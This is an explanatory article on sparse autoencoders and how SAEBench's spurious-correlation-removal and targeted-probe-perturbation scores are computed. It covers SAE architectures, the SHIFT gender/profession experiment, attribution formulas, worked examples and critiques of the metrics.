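# Benchmarking spurious-correlation removal across sparse autoencoder architectures and sizes

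## Sparse autoencoders and removing a concept by switching off latents

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Interpretability researchers, who study what neural networks compute internally, use SAEs because a single direction often matches something a person can name, such as words about nursing. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) tests how cleanly an SAE separates such concepts. An experimenter takes a classifier that relies on the wrong concept, switches off a few SAE units that carry that concept, and measures how far the classifier recovers. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) includes SCR and a related test, targeted probe perturbation (TPP), among its eight measures for comparing SAEs of different designs and sizes.

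### From activations to latents

A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. Between two layers, the model's state at a token is a list of numbers called the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$. In Gemma-2-2B, the small open model used for most SAEBench results, it has 2,304 entries. The SAEs in SAEBench work on the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. People can rarely interpret a single entry of an activation vector, so they look for meaningful directions in the vector space instead.

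An SAE has an encoder and a decoder:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

Each of the $m$ units is a latent. Latent $i$ has an activation value $f_i(\mathbf{x})$, which is zero on most tokens, and a fixed decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$. The function $\sigma$ determines which latents stay on. The SAE's width is $m$, which ranges from 4k to 1M in SAEBench. An SAE for Gemma-2-2B with 65k latents has about 28 times as many directions as the activation vector has entries.

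Training runs the SAE over activations from a large body of text and minimises a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}))$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty $S$ that grows as more latents switch on, although more latents can bring the reconstruction closer to $\mathbf{x}$. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much reconstruction accuracy to trade for sparsity.

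Most papers summarise a finished SAE by two numbers. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. Loss recovered is the share of the model's next-token performance that survives when the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ takes the place of $\mathbf{x}$:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

$H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's ordinary prediction loss, $H^*$ is its loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation vector, and $H_0$ is its loss when zeros replace the whole vector. For example, if these losses were 2, 2.4 and 10, the SAE would recover 95% of the loss.

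That figure makes weak SAEs look better than they are, because the baseline is zeroing the residual stream, which damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 and recovered 98.2% of the loss. But with that reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

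Switching a latent off means zero-ablation: the experimenter sets its activation value to zero and leaves the rest of the activation as it was. For a chosen set $A$ of latents the edited vector is

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \sum_{i \in A} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The formula starts from $\mathbf{x}$ rather than $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ because SCR and TPP add the SAE's reconstruction error back after the edit, so only the contribution of the ablated latents changes. Any part of a concept in the error term therefore stays in the vector, whichever latents the experimenter picks.

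### Six ways to keep latents off

SAE architectures differ mainly in $\sigma$ and $S$. Below, $\mathbf{z} = W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}$ stands for the encoder's values before $\sigma$ acts on them.

The ReLU SAE, which some papers call "standard", is the original design. It sets negative values to zero, $f_i = \max(0, z_i)$, and penalises the sum of the activations, $S = \|\mathbf{f}\|_1$. This sum is a substitute for the number of active latents, which has no useful gradient. However, penalising the sum also shrinks the activations of latents that should be active, which makes reconstruction worse.

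TopK drops the penalty and instead keeps the $k$ largest values on each token and zeroes the others, so the experimenter sets L0 directly. Wide SAEs of any kind tend to accumulate dead latents, which never fire again (up to 90% of all latents in some runs by Gao and colleagues). TopK training therefore adds a small auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones missed.

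With a fixed $k$, the autoencoder uses the same number of latents for every token, whether the token is simple or complex. BatchTopK, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda introduced in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), keeps the $n \times k$ largest values across a batch of $n$ tokens, so each token uses $k$ latents on average. In their runs, some tokens used a single latent and others more than 80. After training, one global threshold replaces the ranking. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), this stops a token's latents from depending on the other tokens in its batch.

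JumpReLU gives every latent its own learned threshold $\theta_i$. The latent keeps its value $z_i$ if $z_i$ exceeds $\theta_i$ and is zero otherwise. The loss penalises L0 directly, using an approximate gradient to handle the discontinuity at the threshold. Because L0 can't be set in advance, Bussmann and colleagues had to tune the penalty until the sparsity came out near their target, which makes it harder to train SAEs with matched sparsity.

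The gated SAE splits the decision in two. One set of encoder values decides whether a latent is on, a second set decides how strongly:

$$f_i = \mathbb{1}[z_i^{\text{gate}} > 0]\cdot \max(0, z_i^{\text{mag}})$$

The sparsity penalty applies only to the gate values, so it no longer shrinks the strengths. An auxiliary loss term trains the gate values to reconstruct $\mathbf{x}$ as well, to keep them meaningful.

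P-annealing keeps the ReLU encoder but changes the penalty during training. The penalty is $S = \sum_i f_i^{\,p}$, where $p$ decreases from 1 towards 0. At $p = 1$, this is the ReLU SAE's penalty. As $p$ falls, $f_i^{\,p}$ approaches 1 for every active latent, however large its activation, so the sum approaches the number of active latents.

### Splitting, absorption and the Matryoshka SAE

All six designs train an SAE to use few latents per token, which does not guarantee one latent per concept. This one-to-one match can fail in two ways that matter for any test that ablates a few latents.

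Wider SAEs are more prone to feature splitting, in which one concept is spread over several narrower latents. For example, a narrow SAE might have one latent for references to women, while a wider one might have separate latents for "she", female first names, and words like "née". Each latent may be easy to interpret, but ablating only one leaves most of the concept in place.

In feature absorption, a general latent fails to fire on some inputs because a more specific latent carries its content there. This happens when one concept implies another. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE with a clean latent for each concept would activate both on a token about pigs. It can activate just one if the "pig" latent also carries the mammal content, and the other latent then represents "mammal, except pigs". Karvonen and colleagues describe a latent for words that start with S that fires on 95% of such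 tokens but misses an arbitrary 5%. Ablating that latent removes the concept from most tokens, but there is no obvious way to tell which tokens still hold it.

The Matryoshka SAE, named after the nested dolls, changes the reconstruction term with these failures in mind. It orders the latents, picks a series of nested prefixes with sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_K = m$, and requires each prefix to reconstruct the activation alone:

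$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \Big\| \mathbf{x} - \Big(\sum_{i \le m_j} f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}\Big)\Big\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ is the auxiliary loss for dead latents. The SAEBench version uses BatchTopK as its activation rule. Training now encourages a "mammal" latent in the first prefix to fire on pigs, because the smallest prefix has to reconstruct pig tokens without any "pig" latent later in the order.

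### SHIFT: a person chooses what to remove

The task behind SCR predates SAEBench and starts with a probe, a linear classifier on activations. The probe computes $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b$ and predicts one label if the result is positive and the other if it is negative. Suppose the goal is to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, and every professor in the training data is a man and every nurse a woman. A probe that classifies by gender then fits the training data as well as one that classifies by profession. Gender here is a spurious correlation, a signal that goes with the right label in training but isn't what the label means.

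Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built this case from Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies with profession and gender labels. They trained a probe on Pythia-70M, a very small open language model, using only male professors and female nurses. They then tested it on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. It named the profession correctly 61.9% of the time overall, and 24.4% of the time on the worst of the four groups. Its answers matched the person's gender (professor for men, nurse for women) 87.4% of the time, so it had mostly learned to detect gender.

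Their remedy was SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming). First, they estimated how much each SAE latent affected the probe's output and kept the 67 influential ones. Next, a person examined the texts on which each of these latents fired most strongly and the words it made the model more likely to produce. One latent fired on female-related words in biographies of women and promoted "husband" and "née", so the person marked it for removal. Another fired on "RN" and "nurse", so the person kept it. The person judged 55 latents irrelevant to profession, and the researchers zero-ablated them. An optional last step was to retrain the probe on the same biased data.

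Ablation alone raised profession accuracy to 88.5% and lowered the match with gender to 54.0%, near chance. Retraining brought profession accuracy to 93.1%, level with the 93.0% of an oracle probe that Marks and colleagues trained on balanced data. The result was attractive because SHIFT never used a biography that broke the link between gender and profession.

In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024), Karvonen, Rager and colleagues re-ran the experiment, varying the type of SAE and where in Pythia-70M they ablated gender latents. "Standard" means the ReLU design.

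| SAEs with ablated latents | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59% |
| Standard, embedding and layers 0–4 (16 SAEs) | 88% |
| Standard, embedding only | 86% |
| Standard, layers 0–4 | 84% |
| Standard, layers 3–4 | 81% |
| Standard, layers 3–4, residual stream only | 79% |
| TopK, layer 4, residual stream only (one SAE) | 90% |

One TopK SAE did slightly better than 16 standard ones, but the two-point margin is weak evidence because each row gives a single figure with no measure of spread. The last two rows are better evidence for the newer design, which scored 90% against 79% for standard SAEs at a similar place in the model. A test that needs one SAE instead of 16 is also far easier to run on many SAEs.

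The third row shows that ablating latents at the embedding recovers nearly the full effect. The embedding is the model's first step, where it looks up a vector for each token before any layer has combined them. In a later Alignment Forum post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, ablating just 10 latents at the embedding gave 85.6%. Deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and training on what remained, with no SAE involved, gave 93.7% for a probe on layer 1 and 86.5% for one on layer 4, where the original probe sat. The professor and nurse result is therefore good evidence that SAE latents can isolate gendered words, but weak evidence that they can isolate anything more abstract.

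The original SHIFT could not serve as a benchmark because it required too much human labour. A person read 67 latents to repair one probe. SAEBench tests more than 200 SAEs on eight pairs of classes each, so at the same rate someone would have to read over 100,000 latents. People also make consistent errors. When Marks and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to describe latents, the researchers often named a topic ("text about politics") and missed a grammatical pattern such as plural nouns.

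Relying on a human judge also makes it hard to separate whether a few of an SAE's latents hold the concept from whether a person can tell that they do. Marks and colleagues had this problem when they tried SHIFT on the model's raw neurons. They could interpret almost none of the neurons, so they abandoned the comparison without getting a score.

Their paper also offers an alternative to human judgment. As a reference point, they picked 55 of the same 67 latents by measured effect on predicting gender, without reading them, and again reached 88.5%. The agreement is partly expected, since any two choices of 55 from 67 share at least 43 latents, and the person's choice did better on the worst group, 76.0% against 62.9%. But selecting by measurement takes seconds and applies the same criterion to every SAE. Karvonen and colleagues tried replacing the person with a language model, and also tried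 ranking the latents with a second probe trained on the spurious label, which requires no judge.

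## Computing the spurious-correlation-removal score

SCR keeps the structure of SHIFT but replaces the human reader with a measurement. Every step happens at one layer, so the language model doesn't need to run again once its activations are stored. Karvonen and colleagues report that SCR takes about six minutes per SAE on a single consumer graphics card, after 22 minutes of setup.

### The data and the biased probe

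SAEBench takes its texts from Bias in Bios, the dataset used for SHIFT, and from Amazon Reviews, which contains product reviews labeled with a category and a rating. The sentiment label comes from the rating. Each task uses only two classes from one dataset.

| Dataset | Two labels per text | Class pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Bias in Bios | Profession, gender | Professor / nurse; architect / journalist; surgeon / psychologist; attorney / teacher |
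| Amazon Reviews | Product category, sentiment | Toys and games / industrial and scientific; office products / pet supplies; electronics / software; CDs and vinyl / books |

For each pair, the experimenter builds a biased set, in which the two labels always coincide, and a balanced set, which has all four label combinations in equal numbers. The experimenter then trains the biased probe on the biased set.

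SAEBench trains the probe on 4,000 texts and tests it on another 1,000, each cut to 128 tokens. In SHIFT, the probe's input was the average of each text's activation vectors. SAEBench trains its probes for 20 passes in batches of 16, with a learning rate of 0.001 and an L1 penalty of 0.001. The L1 penalty adds the sum of the probe's absolute weights to its loss, which pushes small weights to zero. Karvonen and colleagues used five passes in their 2024 paper and listed no penalty, so its scores are not directly comparable with SAEBench's.

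On balanced data, the biased probe's accuracies on the two labels can't average more than 75%. To see why, take the professors and nurses and split the balanced set in half. In one half the labels agree with the training pattern (male professors, female nurses), and in the other they conflict (female professors, male nurses). Let $a$ be the probe's accuracy on the agreeing half. There, an answer that is right about profession is also right about gender. On the conflicting half, every answer is right about exactly one of the two labels. If $q$ is the share of conflicting texts on which the answer matches profession, then

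$$A_{\text{prof}} = \tfrac{1}{2}a + \tfrac{1}{2}q, \qquad A_{\text{gender}} = \tfrac{1}{2}a + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-q)$$

and the average of the two is

$$\frac{A_{\text{prof}} + A_{\text{gender}}}{2} = \frac{a}{2} + \frac{1}{4} \le \frac{3}{4}$$

The 2024 paper's own figures fit this closely. They give each biased probe's accuracy on both labels, before any ablation and after the most successful ablation with any SAE:

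| Model and pair | Gender, before | Profession, before | Gender, after | Profession, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, professor / nurse | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.91 |
| Pythia-70M, architect / journalist | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| Gemma-2-2B, professor / nurse | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Gemma-2-2B, architect / journalist | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.55 |

Before ablation, every row averages 0.745 or 0.75, so these probes made almost no mistakes on texts where the labels agree. The rows differ in $q$. On Gemma's professors and nurses, $q$ is 0.72, meaning the probe followed profession on 72% of the conflicting biographies and gender on the other 28%.

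The same identity holds after ablation because the probe still gives one answer per text, so any large gain in accuracy on one label must come with a loss on the other. A successful ablation changes which label the probe's answer matches when the two labels conflict. For Gemma's professors and nurses, gender accuracy rose by 19 points and profession accuracy fell by 21.

### Why the probe has to learn some of each label

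SCR needs a probe that has learned a mixture, and the biased training set does not guarantee one. Write gender as $s = \pm 1$ and profession as $t = \pm 1$, with $+1$ for men and for professors, and suppose that the probe's output is roughly

$$\alpha s + \beta t + \text{noise}$$

In the biased set $s = t$, so training makes $\alpha + \beta$ large but does not determine how that sum is split between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Ablating a perfect set of gender latents would set $\alpha$ to zero and leave $\beta t$ plus noise. The probe then predicts profession if $\beta$ is well above the noise, but its accuracy on profession stays near 50% if $\beta$ is close to zero, no matter how cleanly the SAE separated the two concepts.

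This picture is simplified, but it matches a problem Karvonen and colleagues ran into. When a probe scored around 50% on one label and 95% on the other, removing the dominant label did little to improve the score on the weaker one. They therefore looked for class pairs where the biased probe scored at least 60% on each label.

Probe batch size affected the mixture of profession and gender that the probe learned. On Gemma-2-2B, a probe trained with a large batch scored below 55% accuracy on gender, so it had learned almost only profession. A smaller batch gave a more even mixture and spread the SAEs' scores further apart. A high learning rate made the direction and strength of the bias vary from run to run.

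The paper doesn't explain the batch-size effect, but one plausible cause is the number of updates. With 4,000 texts, a batch size of 16 gives 250 updates per pass, while a batch size of 250 gives only 16. A probe trained for few updates may have learned only the label that is easiest to read from the activations. Whatever the cause, batch size can change the score of an unchanged SAE. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, an audit of SAEBench, Chanin (2026) warns that SCR values depend on both the batch size and the L1 penalty, and includes a batch-size sweep on synthetic data.

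### On Gemma, the "spurious" label may be the profession

SHIFT is framed as removing gender information so that a classifier classifies people by profession. This task suited Pythia-70M, whose probes relied mostly on gender. Gemma-2-2B's probes relied mostly on profession, so in 2024 Karvonen and colleagues reversed the task by ablating profession latents and measuring the improvement in gender classification.

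The arithmetic explains the reversal. For professors and nurses, Gemma's biased probe already got profession right 86% of the time. If an oracle probe got 95%, removing gender could raise accuracy by at most nine points, and each point would move the SCR score by 0.11. The biased probe started at 64% on gender. If the oracle also got 95% there, accuracy could rise by 31 points, and each would move the score by only 0.03. The wider gap makes it easier to tell SAEs apart.

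"Spurious" in SCR therefore means whichever label the experimenter is trying to remove. The SAEBench paper names gender as the spurious label for Bias in Bios and sentiment for Amazon Reviews, but its main results come from Gemma-2-2B, where the earlier paper had removed profession. A high Gemma score could mean that a few latents represent gender, or that they represent the difference between a nurse and a professor. To tell which, a reader can check the biased probe's accuracy on each label for each pair.

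### Ranking the latents

To find the latents that carry the spurious label, the experimenter trains a second probe to predict that label alone. Call its weights $\mathbf{v}$, to keep them apart from the biased probe's weights $\mathbf{w}$. Each latent then gets an attribution score:

$$I_i = (\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{v})\,(\bar f_i^{\,+} - \bar f_i^{\,-})$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the latent's decoder direction, $\bar f_i^{\,+}$ is the latent's mean activation on texts with the label (say, biographies of women), and $\bar f_i^{\,-}$ is its mean activation on texts without the label.

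The formula follows from the probe being linear. Let $\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$ be the SAE's reconstruction error and $c$ the spurious-label probe's bias term. The probe's output on an activation vector is

$$\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{x} + c = \sum_i f_i\,(\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{v}) + \mathbf{v}\cdot(\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \mathbf{e}) + c$$

so latent $i$ contributes exactly $f_i\,(\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{v})$. Averaging this contribution over each class and subtracting gives $I_i$. If the probe sat at a later layer than the SAE, the contribution would have to pass through the layers in between, and the experimenter would need an approximation that requires extra runs of the model.

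Suppose a latent for the word "she" has $\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{v} = 0.5$, with a mean activation of 2.0 on women's biographies and 0.2 on men's. Its attribution is $0.5 \times 1.8 = 0.9$. A latent for commas might have a larger product with the probe, say 0.8, but if its mean activation is 3.0 in both groups, its attribution is zero, because taking the difference of means cancels activation common to both groups.

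A latent for "he" also gets a positive attribution, because both factors are negative. It pushes the probe away from "woman", and it is less active on women's biographies. A latent gets a negative attribution if its contribution, on average, pushes the probe towards the wrong answer. SCR ranks latents by the absolute value of $I_i$, so these latents can also rank high. The experimenter picks a number N and ablates the N highest-ranked latents.

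Selection uses $\mathbf{v}$, but the test uses $\mathbf{w}$. A latent can be important for predicting gender in general but hardly affect the biased probe, if that probe learned gender from other cues. Ablating that latent then uses one of the N places for little gain.

Chanin's audit describes a different rule, in which SCR picks the latents with the largest difference in mean activation between texts with and without the spurious label. This difference is only the second factor in the attribution formula, so the two rules can rank latents differently. A latent whose mean activation is 4.0 higher for women would rank above the "she" latent by mean difference, but if the dot product of its direction with the probe is only 0.01, its attribution is 0.04.

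The SAEBench paper and the 2024 paper both describe selection by attribution. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (Gupte, Cai and colleagues, 2026), which used the benchmark and tracked SAEs as a language model trained repeatedly on its own output, does too. Probably only the descriptions differ. When Chanin evaluated a 16k-latent SAE from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for Gemma models, the mean SCR score at N = 10 was 0.287, compared with 0.284 in the SAEBench team's published results. This agreement suggests that both used the same procedure, but it doesn't establish which description is accurate. Anyone who reimplements SCR should state the selection rule next to the score.

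### What replaced the human judge

The 2024 paper tested two substitutes for SHIFT's human reader. Like SHIFT, one ranked latents by their effect on the biased probe, but it then used a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to decide which to remove. For each latent, Claude was given five texts that activated it strongly and the five tokens it promoted most, and rated its relation to each concept from 0 to 4. The researchers counted a score of 1 or more as related, a low threshold they chose because Claude often gave related latents a 0.

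The researchers tuned the prompt on 60 latents that they had labelled by hand. Cohen's kappa between Claude's labels and the human labels was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Both values are moderate and above the minimum of about 0.4 that the researchers had set.

The other substitute was the spurious-label probe, which SAEBench adopted to avoid the cost and possible biases of a language model. In the 2024 experiments, Claude judged that most of the latents this probe selected were interpretable, especially for SAEs with an L0 between 20 and 100.

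Karvonen and colleagues also compared SHIFT scores with and without the language-model filter and found a correlation of $r = 0.81$ across SAEs. This is good support for dropping the filter when the SAEs differ a lot, but weaker support for close comparisons, because each set of scores leaves about a third of the variance in the other unexplained. Some agreement is also built in, because the filtered latents are a subset of the unfiltered ones.

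Without the judge, the experimenter also needs disambiguating data, meaning texts that break the correlation between the two labels. Marks and colleagues presented SHIFT as a way to remove an unintended signal without such data. The spurious-label probe needs it because a probe trained on the biased set would have the same inputs and targets as the biased probe, so its ranking could not separate gender from profession. SCR therefore tests whether an SAE represents a concept in a few latents when the experimenter can already identify the concept, not whether a person could have discovered the problem by reading latents.

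### Ablation and the score

With the N latents chosen, the experimenter encodes each balanced test text with the SAE, sets those latents to zero, decodes the rest, and adds the original reconstruction error back:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \hat{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{ablated}} + \mathbf{e}$$

This correction removes only the ablated latents' contribution, so the biased probe's output changes by exactly $-\sum_{i\in A} f_i\,(\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{w})$. Without it, the probe would receive $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{ablated}}$ as input, although it was trained on $\mathbf{x}$. Its accuracy could then shift even with no latents ablated, and poor reconstruction would raise or lower an SAE's score for reasons unrelated to the chosen latents.

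The correction isn't right for every test. RAVEL, an SAEBench measure that edits a model's knowledge of facts such as which country a city is in, leaves the error out because adding it back often lowered the score by about 0.02. The correction also has a drawback in SCR, because an SAE that failed to represent gender at all would leave the probe as biased as before.

The experimenter doesn't retrain the probe after ablation. Three accuracies on the balanced set, all for the intended label, give the score:

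$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

$A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased probe's accuracy before ablation, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is its accuracy after ablation, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of an oracle probe trained directly on the intended label with the correlation removed.

Take Gemma-2-2B's professors and nurses, with gender as the intended label and profession as the one to remove. Gender accuracy rose from 0.64 to 0.83. The 2024 paper gives no oracle accuracy for this pair, so assume 0.95:

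$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{0.83 - 0.64}{0.95 - 0.64} = \frac{0.19}{0.31} \approx 0.61$$

Assuming an oracle accuracy of 0.90 would raise the score to 0.73, and assuming 0.99 would lower it to 0.54. Since 0.83 was the best result from any SAE in the study, 0.61 is near the top of what those SAEs achieved on this pair. For architects and journalists, gender accuracy rose from 0.69 to 0.94, for a score of 0.96 with the same assumed oracle. Because pairs can differ this much on one model, Karvonen and colleagues average over several pairs.

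The original SHIFT result needs no assumed value. Its rise from 61.9% to 88.5%, with an oracle at 93.0%, gives a score of 0.86.

### Reading a score

A score of 1 means that the biased probe, with a few latents zeroed, does as well on the intended label as a probe trained on data without the correlation. For the Gemma Scope SAE that scored 0.287 at N = 10, ablation closed about 29% of the performance gap between the original biased probe and the probe trained without the correlation.

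Scores can slightly exceed 1 because the oracle is a trained probe that makes errors, so its accuracy is not a strict upper limit. When Marks and colleagues retrained their probe after ablation, it reached 93.1% accuracy, which would be just over 1 on this scale.

A score of 0 means that the ablation produced no net gain, and broken SAEs score about 0. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of the same Gemma Scope SAE, so that each latent wrote the wrong direction into the activation. On the four Bias in Bios pairs, the score at N = 10 fell from 0.208 to −0.002. An SAE with random weights and matched sparsity also scored −0.002.

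The score is negative when the ablation lowers the probe's accuracy on the intended label. This can happen if the selected latents encode the intended concept as well as the spurious one. In the Gemma example, an ablation that reduced gender accuracy to 50% would score −0.45.

A score near 0 can mean that the SAE removed none of the spurious concept, or that it removed most of it but damaged the intended concept by a similar amount. The accuracies on the two labels help tell these cases apart. Their sum minus 0.5 is $a$, the accuracy on texts where the labels agree, and a drop in $a$ is a sign of damage. For professors and nurses, ablation lowered $a$ from 1.00 to 0.98 on Gemma and from 0.99 to 0.93 on Pythia-70M. After the Pythia ablation, the probe followed the intended label on nearly all texts where the labels conflict, but it also misclassified some texts that it had previously got right.

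### Retraining, linear erasure and deleting words

SCR makes sense only as a measurement of the SAE, not as a practical way to repair a classifier. The experimenter already has texts in which the two labels don't always coincide, because the oracle, the spurious-label probe and the test all require them. Training a classifier directly on those texts gives the oracle's accuracy, which corresponds to a score of 1, without an SAE.

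Someone who has the labels could also use supervised linear erasure. Its best-known method, LEACE, takes activation vectors labeled for the unwanted concept and computes the smallest edit (in mean squared distance) after which no linear classifier can predict that label better than a constant guess. For a label with two values, this means making the average vector the same for both classes. LEACE also needs disambiguating data, because erasing gender from a set of male professors and female nurses would erase profession too.

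Replacing the ablation step with LEACE and keeping everything else the same would give a score on the same scale. This would be a useful reference point because the frozen probe also limits the score. If the biased probe had learned little about the intended label, even perfect erasure would score below 1, and the LEACE score would show how far below. Karvonen and colleagues mention LEACE among existing erasure methods but give no score for it, explaining that they wanted to measure SAEs, not improve on erasure. SAEBench's charts do include a baseline from principal component analysis, which treats the directions of greatest variance in the activations as latents. Those directions are chosen without using the labels, so beating this baseline is weak evidence of how an SAE compares with supervised erasure.

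Deleting words takes less work than either, and it reached 86.5% accuracy at layer 4 of Pythia-70M. With the baseline and oracle accuracies from the SHIFT experiment, that gives a score of about 0.79, close to SHIFT's 0.86.

The critics who ran this baseline conclude that Bias in Bios is too easy a test to validate SHIFT, because a short list of words reveals gender. Their breakdown by group supports this. When they ablated only the latents outside the embedding, overall accuracy was still 84%, but accuracy on the worst of the four groups was 58.5%, compared with 76% when they ablated all 55. So the later latents carried some gender information, but ablating them alone did not protect the group that the bias hurt most.

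One reply is that it is easy to imagine spurious signals that no word list would catch, and nothing suggests SHIFT would fail on those. A more cautious reply is that the criticism is right and this defence is doubtful. If SHIFT worked on the biographies because ablating those latents amounts to deleting gendered words, it may fail in the same cases as deletion. The results without embedding latents are weak evidence that it would generalise, and only tests on other tasks can settle the matter. On this view, SHIFT still has an advantage, because a person who reads latents may notice a spurious signal that nobody had suspected, while word deletion requires knowing what to delete.

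SCR lacks that advantage because it specifies the spurious label in advance, but the criticism applies to it less in other respects. SAEBench ablates latents in the middle layers, where the vector for a token already includes information from the surrounding text, though a latent there can still respond mainly to the word "she". When the label to remove is profession, deleting pronouns doesn't help, and the equivalent baseline would have to delete words like "nurse" and "RN". The Amazon pairs look like the better test, because reviewers can express sentiment in many more ways than biographers can express gender. The cautious reply suggested using them to compare SHIFT with word deletion, but the critics' published baseline covers only the biographies.

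## Computing the targeted-probe-perturbation score

SCR needs a dataset in which every text has two labels and all four label combinations have enough texts. The biased probe must also pick up on both labels. Few datasets meet these conditions, so Karvonen and colleagues proposed a second score in the 2024 paper, targeted probe perturbation (TPP), which needs only one label per text. It works with any dataset that sorts texts into several classes, such as news articles sorted by topic. The experimenter trains a probe for each class, switches off the latents for one class, and checks whether only that class's probe fails.

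### Five classes and 25 retests

SAEBench makes little use of this freedom. It runs TPP on the same two datasets as SCR, with five classes from each:

| Dataset | Classes |
|---|---|
| Bias in Bios | Dentist, accountant, filmmaker, attorney, architect |
| Amazon Reviews | Electronics, musical instruments, toys and games, industrial and scientific, cell phones and accessories |

The classes within a dataset are deliberately related. Almost any SAE could separate dentists from musical instruments, but separating accountants from attorneys is harder.

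For each class, the experimenter trains a probe to distinguish that class's texts from a random mix of texts from the other four. The accountant probe, for example, decides whether a biography belongs to an accountant. Training uses the same settings as SCR, but with no deliberate bias in the data. The probes must be accurate, because a probe that barely beats guessing has little accuracy to lose. Probes on Pythia-70M were poor at identifying product categories, so Karvonen and colleagues left Amazon Reviews out of their tests on that model.

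Next, the experimenter ranks the latents separately for each class, using SCR's attribution formula with that class's probe. SCR ranks by absolute value, whereas TPP keeps the sign and selects the latents with the highest values. TPP therefore skips latents with a negative attribution, since ablating them would improve the probe's performance.

A latent can have a positive attribution without representing the targeted class. For example, a latent for dental vocabulary pushes the accountant probe towards "no" and is less active on accountants' biographies, so its attribution is positive, like that of the "he" latent in SCR. Ablating it as an "accountant" latent would lower the dentist probe's accuracy, even if the SAE separated the two professions perfectly. Karvonen and colleagues say they want only latents that actively contribute to the targeted class, which would exclude this one. A reimplementation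 of TPP can enforce this by requiring each latent to have a higher mean activation on the targeted class than on the others.

The experimenter then zero-ablates the top N latents for accountants, adds the reconstruction error back as in SCR, and retests all five probes without retraining them. The experimenter restores those latents and repeats the process for architects, then for each of the other three professions. Five ablations with five probes give 25 retests per dataset at each N. After five minutes of setup, TPP takes about two minutes per SAE, a third of SCR's running time.

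The 2024 version could also filter the selected latents with Claude. TPP scores with and without the filter correlated at $r = 0.88$, slightly higher than the 0.81 for SCR.

### The formula and a worked example

Let $A_j$ be the accuracy of class $j$'s probe before any ablation, and $A_{i,j}$ its accuracy after the experimenter ablates the latents chosen for class $i$. The score is

$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \underset{i=j}{\text{mean}}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}) \;-\; \underset{i\neq j}{\text{mean}}\,(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

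The left-hand mean is the average drop on the targeted probes, and the right-hand mean is the average drop on all the others.

Here is an invented example with three classes. Each cell gives the drop in one probe's accuracy:

| Latents ablated | Accountant probe | Attorney probe | Dentist probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | **0.20** | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Attorney | 0.05 | **0.16** | 0.00 |
| Dentist | 0.01 | 0.01 | **0.12** |

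The drops on the diagonal average 0.16. The six off-target drops add up to 0.12, so they average 0.02, and

$$S_{\text{TPP}} = 0.16 - 0.02 = 0.14$$

Scoring each class separately and then averaging gives the same result. Accountants score $0.20 - 0.025 = 0.175$, attorneys $0.135$ and dentists $0.11$, which average 0.14.

The full matrix is more informative than the score. Most of the off-target damage here is between the accountant and attorney probes, so the SAE probably uses some of the same latents for both professions. Dentists have the cleanest separation but the lowest score of the three, because ablating their latents did the least damage to their own probe.

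### Errors in the printed formulas

A reader who implements TPP from the SAEBench paper will get the wrong sign. Karvonen and colleagues print the differences as $A_{i,j} - A_j$, accuracy after ablation minus accuracy before, which is negative whenever ablation does damage. The example above would score

$$(-0.16) - (-0.02) = -0.14$$

and a better SAE would score lower still. Their text describes a high score as good, and their published results are positive. For the 16k-latent Gemma Scope SAE that Chanin used to check his own setup against theirs, they report 0.140 at N = 50 and 0.394 at N = 500. The mistake is therefore in the printed formula and not in the results.

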